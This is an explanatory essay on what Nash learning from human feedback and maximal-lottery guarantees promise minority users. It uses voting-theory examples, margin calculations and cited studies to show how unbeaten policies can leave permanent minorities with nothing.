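# What minimax preference guarantees do and do not promise to minority users

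## What does it mean that no rival policy beats this one?

A large language model first learns to predict text from a huge body of writing. This makes it fluent but not reliably helpful, so developers train it further on human judgments of its answers. Most of these judgments are comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to respond to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer recommends apologizing politely and proposing a new deadline. The other recommends saying that you were busy and that professors have to deal with it. Nearly everyone will pick the apology, and the model learns to answer politely from many such choices.

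Many prompts divide people, though, and more careful labelling won't remove the disagreement. Developers still train one model, so the training method has to settle the disagreement somehow. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that fitting a model to conflicting judgments is therefore a way of aggregating preferences, like an election, even when developers treat it as plain statistics.

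Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) aims for a model that no rival beats when a randomly drawn person compares their answers. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium of a game between two models, not to Nash welfare, which is the product of people's utilities. When the public is divided, whether an unbeaten model is fair to people who are repeatedly on the losing side depends on exactly what "unbeaten" means.

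### From comparisons to margins

Annotators are the people whose comparisons are used in training. Each comparison is recorded as a prompt, the answer the annotator chose, and the answer they rejected. Training adjusts a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each possible response to each prompt. A language model is a policy because it samples its text and may answer the same prompt differently each time.

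For a given prompt and two responses, y and z, the *population preference* P(y over z) is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers y to z. If ties count half for each side, P(y over z) and P(z over y) add up to 1. The *margin* of y over z is P(y over z) minus P(z over y). If 65% of people prefer y, the population preference is 0.65 and the margin is 0.30. A positive margin means a majority prefers y.

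Developers observe only some annotators, on some prompts and some pairs of responses, rather than the whole population. Halpern and colleagues point out that the learned preferences must then generalize to unseen responses, to unseen prompts and from the sampled annotators to the wider public. If the annotators are not a representative sample of users, P describes the annotators' preferences rather than the users'.

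A *Condorcet winner* is a response that beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote. When there is one, it is the obvious candidate for an unbeaten response. But there may be none, even if every person ranks the responses consistently. Zeng and colleagues show this with an example of three people and three responses. Two people prefer the first response to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first, so each response loses to another.

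Suppose groups of unequal size now hold the same three rankings, and each person gets a utility of 1 from their first choice, 0.5 from their second and 0 from their last.

| Group | Share of people | First choice (1) | Second choice (0.5) | Last choice (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 45% | A | B | C |
| b | 35% | B | C | A |
| c | 20% | C | A | B |

The margins follow by adding up the groups on each side:

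| Comparison | Groups in favour | Population preference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | a and c | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| B over C | a and b | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| C over A | b and c | 0.55 | 0.10 |

A clear majority prefers A to B, a very large one prefers B to C, and a slim one prefers C to A. There is therefore no Condorcet winner. Whichever answer the model gives, more than half of the people prefer a specific alternative.

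The utilities are an added assumption, since annotators report only which answer they prefer. The margins would be the same even if group c cared ten times as much about the outcome as group a. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that two populations can produce identical comparison data and still differ in which response gives higher average utility.

### Other ways to use the same comparisons

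Bradley-Terry reward learning, the standard method, is one of NLHF's two main competitors. It fits a single score r to each response so that P(y over z), the probability that y is preferred to z, is close to σ(r(y) − r(z)). The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the score difference into a probability. The method then trains the policy toward high-scoring responses.

A worst-group objective divides people into groups and trains the policy for whichever group it currently serves worst, by minimising the largest group loss or maximising the smallest group reward. Unlike the other two methods, it requires a way to tell the groups apart.

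Scores cannot reproduce a circle like the one above, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Bradley-Terry training therefore has to get at least one of these preferences wrong. In the ideal case, it ranks responses by Borda score, their average probability of beating a randomly drawn alternative. NLHF uses the pairwise preferences directly, so it doesn't need to rank the responses.

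### The game and why its value is one half

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, begin by training a preference model. It takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. They then extend the idea from responses to whole policies. Draw a prompt at random, let each policy produce a response, draw a person, and ask which response that person prefers. P(π over π′) is the probability that the person picks the response from policy π. The objective is

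max over π, min over π′, of P(π over π′).

The worst-case win rate of a candidate policy π is its win rate against the rival π′ that does best against it. The minimax policy is the candidate with the highest worst-case win rate.

No policy can guarantee a win rate above one half against every rival. A rival can always be an exact copy of the policy, and the win rate against a copy is one half.

It is harder to show that some policy reaches the ceiling. Call v the highest win rate that a player of this game can guarantee. The game is symmetric, since both players choose from the same set of policies, so v is also the most the opponent can guarantee. It is also constant-sum, since the two win rates add up to 1, so the lowest win rate to which the opponent can hold the first player is 1 − v. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that, in such a game with finitely many options where players may randomise,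 the most one player can guarantee equals the least to which the other can hold them. So v = 1 − v, which makes v one half, and some policy wins at least half the time against every rival, whatever the preferences are.

That argument depends on allowing policies to randomise. In the three-group example, a policy that always answers A wins only 45% of comparisons against one that always answers C. A policy that always answers B can fall to 35%, and one that always answers C to 20%. Only a policy that mixes its answers can win at least half its comparisons against every rival here. If there were a Condorcet winner, the unbeaten policy would give that answer every time.

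In practice, the result is approximate. If the preference model is wrong by at most 0.03 on every pair, a policy that is unbeaten according to the model could still win as few as 47% of real comparisons against some rival.

The *KL penalty* also changes the guarantee. This training term keeps the new policy π close to a reference policy μ, usually the model as it stood before preference training. The penalty is proportional to KL(π, μ), the average of log(π(y)/μ(y)) over the responses y that π produces. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as π favours responses that μ rarely gives. Munos and colleagues include it because the preference model may be more accurate near μ, or because developers may want to stay near a policy they know to be safe.

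With the penalty at strength τ, each player pays for its own distance from the reference. The game stays symmetric and has exactly one equilibrium policy, π*, but the one half now applies to the penalised result. Rearranging gives

P(π* over π′) ≥ 1/2 + τ · [KL(π*, μ) − KL(π′, μ)].

The trained policy beats or ties every rival that stays at least as close to the reference model as it does. A rival that moves further away may win most comparisons without violating the guarantee. This limits the guarantee's value to users whose preferred answers were rare in the reference model.

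Munos and colleagues also tried the method on text summarisation, comparing fourteen models pairwise. The best NLHF version, trained against a blend of itself and its starting point, beat all thirteen others, with win rates from 0.53 to 0.98. Its win rate against a model trained with a conventional reward was 0.598. But the judge was another language model, PaLM 2 Large, and the test covered only thirteen of the many possible rivals. Munos and colleagues say that they meant to show the method can be implemented, and that the comparison with reward training isn't a fair test of which is better.

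### One idea with several names

Voting theorists had this idea decades earlier. Kreweras described it in 1965, and Fishburn (1984) developed it independently in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*. His procedure uses votes on pairs of options to construct a lottery over the options that is socially preferred at least as much as every other lottery, then draws the winner from it. Researchers now call such a lottery a maximal lottery.

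*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) reports that Kreweras used only the sign of each margin, while Fishburn's definition also allowed its size to count. With signs alone, the slim majority for C over A in the three-group example would count as much as the four-fifths majority for B over C. NLHF uses the sizes, so this difference matters when comparing the old results with the new.

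Brandl and colleagues list later rediscoveries of maximal lotteries by economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists. They also prove that, under mild background conditions, the maximal lottery is the only probabilistic voting rule that satisfies two kinds of consistency, which helps explain its appeal. First, if two separate electorates both accept a lottery, the merged electorate must accept it too. Second, adding variants of one option must not change the chances of unrelated options.

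The idea reappeared in research on *dueling bandits*, where a system learns from comparisons between pairs of options, such as two rankings of web search results. Most earlier work had assumed a Condorcet winner. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, objected that real problems regularly lack one, and proposed the "von Neumann winner", a randomised policy that beats or ties every other. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, applied the concept to learning from human feedback in general, and Munos and colleagues built NLHF around it for language models. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, later proved that the NLHF objective without the KL penalty yields the maximal lottery.

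An unbeaten policy, a von Neumann winner, a maximal lottery and the Nash solution are the same object. Researchers are still working on how to compute it for a real language model. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) show that the standard iterative method can become exponentially less efficient at learning as the KL penalty weakens, and they offer a variant that avoids this problem.

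### What the one half averages over

The win rate in the guarantee is an average over prompts, sampled responses and people. These averages are not equally harmless.

If a policy's answer to one prompt can be changed without affecting its answers to others, a policy that no rival beats on average is also unbeaten on every prompt that has any chance of coming up. Suppose it lost to some rival answer on one such prompt. Another rival could give that winning answer and copy the policy everywhere else, where the two would tie. This rival's overall win rate would exceed one half, which contradicts the assumption that the policy is unbeaten. In a real network, however, changing the behaviour on one prompt also affects others. If the rivals are only other versions of the same network, the guarantee holds only on average, so the policy could lose regularly on questions about religion and make up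 the loss on questions about cooking.

The guarantee holds on average over sampled responses, so it applies to the mixture and not to any single answer drawn from it. A user who asks once gets only one answer, and in the three-group example some majority would always have preferred another answer to that one.

The average over people matters most for minorities. A win rate of one half against some rival could mean that every person prefers the policy's answer half the time, or that half of the people always prefer it and the other half never do. The objective's value is the same in both cases.

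The copying argument does not help here either, because a rival can vary its answer by prompt, but not by person unless the prompt shows who is asking. In the setting of Dudík and colleagues, the context that a policy responds to may include a description of the user. A policy could then be unbeaten among users of each description, provided that the comparisons for that description came from people who share those users' preferences. When the prompt doesn't identify the user in this way, everyone faces the same policy, and training uses only their combined preferences. Between A and C, the 45% in group a and the 55% in groups b and c become a single margin of 0.10 for C, which does not record who was outvoted.

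## How badly can a minority fare under an unbeaten policy?

A pooled margin does not record who lost, but anyone who knows the groups can take it apart again. Let group g make up a share w_g of the population, and let P_g(y over z) be the probability that a randomly drawn member of that group prefers y to z. Drawing a person at random amounts to drawing a group in proportion to its size and then drawing one of its members. The population preference is therefore a share-weighted sum:

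P(y over z) = Σ w_g · P_g(y over z), summed over all groups g.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, 2025) use this sum to ask whether preference training serves groups in proportion to their size. The sum also works for whole policies, since a policy's win rate is an average over the responses it produces.

### What the one half leaves for a single group

Single out one group with share w and lump everyone else together as "the rest". If π is unbeaten, then against any rival π′

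w · P_g(π over π′) + (1 − w) · P_rest(π over π′) ≥ 1/2.

The guarantee constrains only the total. The group can do worst when everyone else prefers π, because P_rest is then 1 and the group has to supply only what is missing. That gives w · P_g ≥ 1/2 − (1 − w) = w − 1/2, and dividing by w gives a floor on the group's win rate:

P_g(π over π′) ≥ 1 − 1/(2w).

| Group's share w | Lowest win rate the guarantee allows |
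|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 (the formula gives −0.25, which rules nothing out) |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1/6 |
| 0.8 | 0.375 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 |

The floor is above zero only if the group is more than half of the population. For any smaller group, the policy could lose every comparison against some rival and still satisfy the guarantee.

The inequality alone gives a weak bound, even for majorities, because it takes into account only the group's size. If everyone in a 60% group has the same favourite response, that response is a Condorcet winner and they get it every time. The floor of 1/6 matters when the group is divided. Suppose just over half of all people prefer y to z, made up of the whole 40% outside the group and about a sixth of the 60% inside it. The unbeaten policy always answers y, although only about a sixth of the group prefers y to z.

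In practice the floor is lower still. If errors in the preference model reduce the guaranteed win rate from 0.50 to 0.47, the floor for a 60% group drops from 0.167 to 0.117. Because w is the group's share of annotators rather than users, a group that makes up 60% of users but only 45% of annotators has no floor.

### Two responses and a 60/40 split

The zero in the table is not just a gap in the proof. Take a prompt with two possible responses, where 60% of people prefer y and 40% prefer z, and let a policy answer z with probability q. Against a rival that always answers y, the policy ties when it answers y and wins 40% of the time when it answers z. Its win rate is

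0.5(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.5 − 0.1q,

which is below one half for any q above zero. So the only unbeaten policy answers y every time, and the minority gets its favourite with probability zero. Against a rival that always answers z, this policy wins 60% of comparisons overall, all of them in the majority and none in the minority.

A smaller majority would have the same effect. Kim and colleagues point out that even a tiny lead gives one side all the probability, and that a tiny shift of opinion the other way then reverses the outcome completely.

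With more responses, even the winning group can be small. Kim and colleagues construct a case in which each of M responses is the favourite of about 1/M of the people, and everyone is indifferent among the other responses. If one group is slightly larger than average and another slightly smaller, the larger group's favourite narrowly beats every other response and gets probability one. With ten responses, about nine tenths of the people never get their first choice.

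In the 60/40 case, the minority gets nothing even though the comparisons show that 40% of people want z. A developer could instead pick a person at random and give that person's favourite, a rule that voting theorists call *random dictatorship*. The policy would then answer z 40% of the time. But it wins only 46% of comparisons against a policy that always answers y, so NLHF would not produce it. Random dictatorship would also be worse for the majority, which would get its favourite 60% of the time instead of always.

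The KL penalty softens the result by pulling the policy towards the reference model, not by giving the minority's preferences more weight. With two responses, the penalised equilibrium multiplies the reference model's odds of y against z by e^(0.1/τ), where 0.1 is half the margin and τ is the strength of the penalty. If the reference model gives both responses equally often, z keeps a probability of 27% at τ = 0.1 and less than one in 20,000 at τ = 0.01. If the reference model gives z only 5% of the time, z keeps about 2% at τ = 0.1.

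Asking again doesn't help a dissatisfied user either. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) study a model that draws k responses and lets the user pick the best one. They prove that some policy can guarantee a win rate of k/(k + 1) against any rival that gives a single response, which is 2/3 with two draws and 3/4 with three. To reach 2/3 with two draws, a policy has to give some probability to every response that is the favourite of more than a third of people, which would include z. An NLHF policy may produce the same majority response on every draw, and they show that its guarantee can then stay at about one half however many draws the user gets.

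Some evidence suggests that real groups lose out this way. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same rule to the choice between whole language models, using votes from LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers. The rule put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the strongest model on average but did markedly worse among people writing in some languages. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used people's ratings of four coffees and found that NLHF raised average welfare compared with serving a coffee at random, but lowered it for several subgroups.

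### Permanent and rotating minorities

How much a zero on one prompt matters depends on what happens on the other prompts. For example, suppose two populations each consist of three equal groups. Every prompt has two responses, and two groups prefer one while the third group prefers the other.

In the first population, group 3 dissents on every prompt. In the second, the groups take turns dissenting, each on a third of the prompts. In both populations, the unbeaten policy always gives the majority's response. The table shows how often each group gets its favourite response under this policy and under random dictatorship.

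| Population | Rule | Groups 1 and 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent minority | Unbeaten policy | 100% | 0% |
| Permanent minority | Random dictatorship | 67% | 33% |
| Rotating minority | Unbeaten policy | 67% | 67% |
| Rotating minority | Random dictatorship | 56% | 56% |

When the minority rotates, each group wins twice as often as it loses under the unbeaten policy, which is better than it would do under a random draw. If group 3 is always the minority, it loses so that the others can gain, and it never gains in return. Whether that is unjust is a question for later, but the "you win some, you lose some" defence of majority rule applies only when the minority rotates.

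A training set that records only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one does not show which of the two populations it came from, because in both, two thirds of the records on every prompt favour one response and one third favour the other. Collecting more records doesn't help. The limit is in the data, so it applies to Bradley-Terry reward learning as well as to NLHF.

Labels that link each annotator's answers would show whether the minority is permanent or rotating. If it is permanent, everyone who dissented on one randomly chosen prompt would also dissent on another, whereas only about a third would if it rotates. Halpern and colleagues report a related result for a single prompt. One comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, but two comparisons per person can identify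 the mix of opinion types under mild conditions.

Adding annotator labels to the data would not by itself change what NLHF produces, however, because NLHF uses only the pooled preferences. The labels would let a developer notice that one group keeps losing, but addressing that would require a different objective or a policy conditioned on who is asking.

### Caring more does not help

In the earlier 60/40 split, the majority might only slightly prefer y, with each member getting a utility of 0.55 from y and 0.45 from z, while the minority strongly prefers z, with each member getting 1 from z and 0 from y. Average utility is then 0.33 for y and 0.67 for z, about twice as much. The unbeaten policy still answers y every time, because 60% of users still prefer y.

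The guarantee also favors neither compromise nor division. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half of the people 3 and the other half 1. Someone concerned about the worse-off half would choose the first response. But half of the people prefer each response, so the margin is zero and every mixture of the two is unbeaten.

Strength of preference can still affect the result if people who barely care also answer inconsistently. Suppose the 60% pick y only 55% of the time, because they hardly notice the difference, while the 40% pick z every time. Then y wins 33% of the comparisons and the policy switches to z. A minority can't rely on this, because the effect depends on how noisy the annotators' answers are and disappears if they reliably spot small differences.

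### What the guarantee does give a minority

However, an unbeaten policy has properties that hold for everyone, including minorities. Voting theorists have proved several of them for maximal lotteries, the older name for unbeaten policies.

An unbeaten policy never gives a response that everyone ranks below some other available response. Brandl and colleagues credit this observation to Fishburn. To see why it holds, suppose everyone prefers x to d, but the policy sometimes answers d. Consider a rival policy that gives the same answers, except that it answers x wherever the original would answer d. If each person's ranking is consistent, x does at least as well as d against every response, and it beats d outright. The rival would win more than half of the comparisons, so the original policy would not be unbeaten.

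This argument fails if even one person dissents, so it can't help a minority that wants something the majority dislikes. It can help when the majority is indifferent, because it also works if some people prefer x to d and nobody prefers d to x. Suppose y has two wordings that the 60% find equally good, but the 40% find one of them insulting. The insulting wording then gets probability zero. The minority still doesn't get z, but it gets the version of y that it minds least.

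Consistency across variants of one option prevents exact duplicates of a majority's favourite from crowding out the alternatives. This matters because language models readily reword one answer many times. But a minority benefits only if its favourite, z, had some probability to begin with. If z had zero probability, it had none to lose, and adding copies of z doesn't raise it above zero.

The protection is also fragile. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can still affect the lottery, however close they are to the original. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) reports the same weakness in other voting rules that handle exact copies well, such as instant-runoff voting, although those rules often handle near-copies well in real election data.

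Adding a substantively different response can greatly change how a minority fares. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example in which two thirds of voters prefer one option to another, so the less popular option has probability zero. Adding a third option creates a cycle in which each option loses to another by majority vote. The policy then has to mix its answers, and the less popular option's probability rises to 1/3, although no voter has changed their preference between the original two. A minority's outcome therefore depends partly on which other responses the model can generate.

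If a minority and a larger population each accept a policy in their own comparisons, the pooled population accepts it too. This is because the policy's pooled win rate is the share-weighted average of its win rates in the two populations, and if both are at least one half, so is their average. The property does not apply when the two populations accept different policies, which is when a minority most needs help.

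Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extend the uniqueness theorem for maximal lotteries to elections with a finite number of voters and show which of its axioms excludes proportional treatment. Random dictatorship passes the pooling test but fails a stronger axiom on similar responses, which requires the odds between two variants of an answer to be the same as if those variants were the only options. This axiom gives the whole population influence over which variant comes up, whereas random dictatorship leaves that choice to the people who want some version of the answer. A minority might well prefer random dictatorship on this point, so it has reason to question the axiom, even though the axiom looks natural.

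A group also never loses on balance by adding its comparisons, as Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015) prove in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*. Let p be the unbeaten policy with the group's comparisons and p′ the unbeaten policy without them. The full population does not prefer p′ to p, because p is unbeaten there. The people outside the group do not prefer p to p′, because p′ is unbeaten among them. The group's own margin for p over p′ is the total margin minus the outsiders' margin, so it cannot be negative.

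So a group of any size has a win rate of at least one half against one particular policy, the one that training would have produced without the group's comparisons. Moulin proved in 1988 that no voting rule can give a comparable guarantee if it always elects a Condorcet winner and never randomises. But the guarantee may not help the group. In the 60/40 case, the policy answers y with or without the minority's comparisons, so the group's win rate of one half is a tie between two identical policies.

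Some groups can do better by lying about their preferences. Kim and colleagues describe three groups with shares of 5/12, 1/4 and 1/3, where the largest group's favourite initially gets probability one. The 1/3 group is indifferent between the other two groups' favourites. If its members claim to prefer the smallest group's favourite to the largest group's, they create a cycle of majorities, and the probability of their own favourite rises from zero to one half. This takes coordination and knowledge of what the others want, so an ordinary minority can hardly rely on it.

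These results concern the objective without the KL penalty. According to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), Korkmaz has shown that the pooling property and a modified form of the unanimity property still hold when the penalty is included.

### When one network has to answer every prompt

The analysis so far treats each prompt as a separate election. But the win rate that Munos and colleagues use is an average over prompts, so a network that can't adjust its answer to each prompt separately may end up with a lower win rate on one prompt in exchange for a higher one on another.

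Take an extreme case, in which a model can be either blunt or tactful but has to be the same everywhere. Questions about cooking make up 95% of prompts, and 55% of people prefer blunt answers to them. Questions about religion make up the other 5%, and every single person prefers tactful answers there. The blunt model's win rate against the tactful one is

0.95 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.5225.

The blunt model wins, although nobody wants blunt answers to questions about religion. If tone could be set separately for the two kinds of prompt, the unbeaten policy would be blunt about cooking and tactful about religion. So when capacity is limited, even an unbeaten policy can give responses that everyone ranks below another.

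The mechanism doesn't depend on the invented numbers, although a large network can distinguish cooking from religion and real trade-offs will be less crude. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar theorem for reward learning. When a reward model scores responses by a fixed linear formula, fitting it to everyone's comparisons can make it score one response above another that every annotator prefers, because the same few parameters also have to fit all the other comparisons.

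Such a trade depends on how often each prompt comes up and how lopsided opinion on it is, not on how much the answer matters to the people asking. A small group is likely to send only a small share of the prompts, so the questions that matter mainly to its members carry little weight in the average, and a network short of capacity can get them wrong without lowering its win rate much.

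## When does an unbeaten policy mix its answers, and whom does that serve?

If 60% of people prefer one of two responses, the unbeaten policy always gives that one, but it has to mix several responses when majorities form a cycle. Some researchers see this mixing as NLHF's main benefit for minorities. A reward-trained model gives only its highest-scoring response if training runs long enough, while a policy that mixes sometimes gives others, even if the objective has no term that rewards variety.

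Munos and colleagues argue for mixed answers using an example with three responses and three types of people. Each type cares about only one pair of responses: type 1 prefers y2 to y1, type 2 prefers y1 to y3, and type 3 prefers y3 to y2. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population and the other types 1/3 + ε/2 each, where ε is a small number. When ε is just above zero, Bradley-Terry reward learning scores y1 highest, and the trained policy answers y1 every time. When ε is just below zero, the trained policy answers y2 every time. The unbeaten policy gives each response about a third of the time in both cases. Munos and colleagues judge this solution "more aligned with the diversity of human preferences".

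Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no two responses tie, the unbeaten policy mixes exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. If a policy always answers y and a majority prefers some z to y, a rival that always answers z beats it. A policy with only one answer can therefore be unbeaten only if that answer is a Condorcet winner. If y is a Condorcet winner and a policy sometimes gives other answers, a rival that always answers y beats it, because the rival ties when the policy answers y and wins more than half the time otherwise.

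The policy therefore never mixes just two responses, because a majority would prefer one of them and a rival that always gave that one would win. Even when some of the responses form a cycle, the policy may not mix. Liu and colleagues describe four responses, three of which form a cycle, but the fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so the unbeaten policy always gives the fourth.

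### How often is there no winner?

Liu and colleagues then argue that a Condorcet winner usually won't exist. They imagine m annotators who each rank n responses, where each response has a positive weight. An annotator draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, removes it, and repeats this with the remaining responses until all are ranked. This is the Luce model, and with equal weights it makes every ranking equally likely.

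If the number of annotators, m, is at least three and the weights stay between two fixed positive bounds, the probability of a Condorcet winner goes to zero as the number of responses, n, grows. Up to logarithmic factors, it shrinks like n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. With three annotators this is 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves the probability. With an even number of annotators it is 1/n.

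The result holds under some departures from the model, such as when just under half of the annotators have arbitrary rankings. Liu and colleagues also ran simulations with three to six annotators and 100 to 400 responses, in which one response had up to 1.65 times the weight of the others. That response's chance of winning shrank at the predicted rate. Since a language model can produce practically unlimited responses, they conclude that NLHF can preserve minority preferences "without explicit regularization".

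But the model has no minorities in the usual sense. All annotators draw their rankings from the same distribution, so they differ only by chance. No religion, language or political outlook sets any group apart, and being outvoted on one prompt doesn't make an annotator more likely to be outvoted on the next.

The missing winner also depends on having few annotators. In the Luce model, the probability that an annotator ranks y above z is λ(y)/(λ(y) + λ(z)), where λ is the weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with log λ as the score. Across the whole population, the response with the largest weight therefore beats every other, and Liu and colleagues prove that NLHF gives a single response when preferences follow that formula. The cycles appear because a handful of annotators rank a vast number of responses, so the mixture in this model preserves sampling noise. If a developer keeps the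 responses fixed and recruits more and more annotators, the cycles and the mixing disappear.

The bounds on the weights matter too, because they rule out responses that almost everyone ranks below the good ones, and most of what a language model could write in reply to a prompt is of that kind. A million poor answers would raise n without adding a serious rival to the best answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that annotators typically rank only a few responses, and that training stops before it converges. With only three responses, they estimate that a cycle arises in about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings.

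The Luce model therefore doesn't show how often real responses lack a winner. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) describes a method that could help measure this. It samples a set of responses to a prompt, compares every pair with a learned preference model and computes the unbeaten mixture over that set. Counting how often the mixture is a single answer would give an estimate of how often a winner exists, although a learned preference model may understate real disagreements between people.

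*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests a preference model on cyclic preferences, with 216 to 363 examples in each of four datasets. The researchers built these cycles from ratings of the same responses on several criteria, not from people's votes, so honesty might decide one comparison and helpfulness the next.

On some divisive questions, one response is guaranteed to beat every other. Suppose the responses run from one political extreme to the other, and each person prefers responses closer to their own position. The median person's favourite then beats any response to its left, because everyone from the median rightward prefers it, and by the same reasoning it beats any response to its right. Duncan Black published this result in 1948. On such a question, the unbeaten policy always gives the median answer, and people on either wing never get their favourite.

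### Who gets the probability in a cycle

Cycles are still possible, so it matters whom a mixture serves. In the earlier three-group example, groups a, b and c favour A, B and C respectively. A beats B by a margin of 0.30, B beats C by 0.60, and C beats A by 0.10. Because there is no Condorcet winner, the policy has to mix all three answers.

Such a policy must exactly tie with any rival that always gives one of the three responses. Against a rival that always answers A, it loses 0.30 whenever it answers B and gains 0.10 whenever it answers C. Against a rival that always answers B, it gains 0.30 with A and loses 0.60 with C. Writing p for the probability of each response, the two ties require

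0.30 · p(B) = 0.10 · p(C) and 0.30 · p(A) = 0.60 · p(C).

Since the probabilities add up to 1, the policy answers A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%. The expected utilities below use the earlier values of 1 for a first choice, 0.5 for a second and 0 for a last.

| Group | Share of people | Favourite | Probability of favourite | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 45% | A | 60% | 0.65 |
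| b | 35% | B | 10% | 0.25 |
| c | 20% | C | 30% | 0.60 |

Mixing helps both smaller groups compared with a policy that always answers A, which would give group b a utility of 0 and group c a utility of 0.5. But it doesn't help them in proportion to their size. Group c is much smaller than group b, yet it gets its favourite three times as often.

This is because each response's probability rises with the margin between the other two. B gets little because A and C are nearly tied, and C gets more because A beats B comfortably. The more the policy loses to A by answering B, the more often it has to answer C to make up for it. The number of people who most want B or C doesn't directly affect these probabilities.

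Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) analyse the same three rankings with arbitrary group sizes in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*. When we solve their version for the unbeaten policy, B's probability is one minus twice group a's share, as long as every group's share is below one half. So it would still be 10% if groups b and c swapped sizes.

A group can even lose by growing. Suppose group a gains members from group b while group c stays at 20%:

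| Shares of a, b, c | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected utilities of a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| 45%, 35%, 20% | 60%, 10%, 30% | 0.65, 0.25, 0.60 |
| 48%, 32%, 20% | 60%, 4%, 36% | 0.62, 0.22, 0.66 |
| 51%, 29%, 20% | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1, 0, 0.50 |

When group a grows from 45% to 48%, the policy becomes no more likely to choose A, the group's favourite. Probability moves from the group's second choice to its last. This benefits group c, whose size hasn't changed. Once group a passes one half, A becomes a Condorcet winner and the policy always chooses it. The smooth response to population changes that Munos and colleagues describe therefore holds only while the cycle lasts.

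Their own example has the same mismatch between how common a type is and how often its preferred response comes up. The unbeaten policy gives y1 and y2 a probability of 1/3 + ε/2 each, and y3 a probability of 1/3 − ε. With ε = 0.1, type 1 is the rarest at 23% of people, but its preferred response, y2, comes up 38% of the time. Type 3 makes up 38% of people, but its preferred response, y3, comes up only 23% of the time. Type 3 cares only about the choice between y3 and y2, and it gets y2, which it likes less, more often.

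The discrepancy is small when ε is small, but Munos and colleagues' solution holds for any ε between −1/3 and 1/3. When ε is −1/3, type 1 makes up two thirds of the population. The solution then gives a probability of only 1/6 to the response type 1 prefers, 1/6 to the one it likes less, and 2/3 to y3, about which it has no view.

### Favourites that get nothing

With four responses, a favourite can drop out of the mixture altogether, even if it belongs to the cycle. Consider three groups of equal size:

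| Group | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y2 | y3 | y4 | y1 |
| 2 | y3 | y1 | y2 | y4 |
| 3 | y4 | y1 | y2 | y3 |

With these rankings, y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3, y3 beats y4 and y4 beats y1, each by two to one. Liu and colleagues give an example with the same preferences, where the only unbeaten policy gives y1, y2 and y3 a third of the time each and never gives y4. Group 3 therefore never gets its favourite, y4, while y1, which is nobody's favourite, comes up as often as any other answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an unbeaten policy can overlook some preferences in this way and call for methods that don't.

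They also prove that an unbeaten policy draws only on the *Smith set*, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. The policy can therefore give varied answers but never the one a large minority likes best. Suppose 40% of people rank z first, everyone else ranks it last, and both camps are evenly divided among the cyclic rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. A, B and C each beat z by 60% to 40%, so the policy gives each of them a third of the time and never gives z, even though z is the favourite of 40% of people and each of the others is the favourite of only 20%.

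Pásztor and colleagues also object to mixing because randomness can be undesirable where people need consistent answers. They replace the simultaneous game with a sequential one, in which a "Leader" policy answers first and a "Follower" policy sees that answer and offers the response most likely to beat it. In the three-group example, with no KL penalty, the Leader answers A, because A's worst win rate, 45%, is higher than B's or C's. The Follower then offers C and, when asked to improve on C, offers B.

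A member of group b therefore sees B by the third attempt, whereas three independent draws from the unbeaten policy would include B only 27% of the time. But taking turns doesn't help the minority in a 60/40 split between two responses, because the Follower has no response that beats the majority's answer.

### A test with three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested whether training produces these mixtures. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to choose a favourite colour from red, green and blue. For each invented population, they generated 2,048 comparisons. They trained one copy of the model with Bradley-Terry reward learning and another with a self-play method that aims at the unbeaten policy.

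When three equal groups held cyclic preferences, the self-play copy gave each colour about a third of the time. The reward-trained copy settled on green, an arbitrary choice because the population favoured no colour overall. So self-play training can reach the mixture, at least when the answers are single words. But we can't tell from equal groups whether the probabilities follow group sizes or margins, because both predict a third for each colour. Testing a population divided 45/35/20 would distinguish the two.

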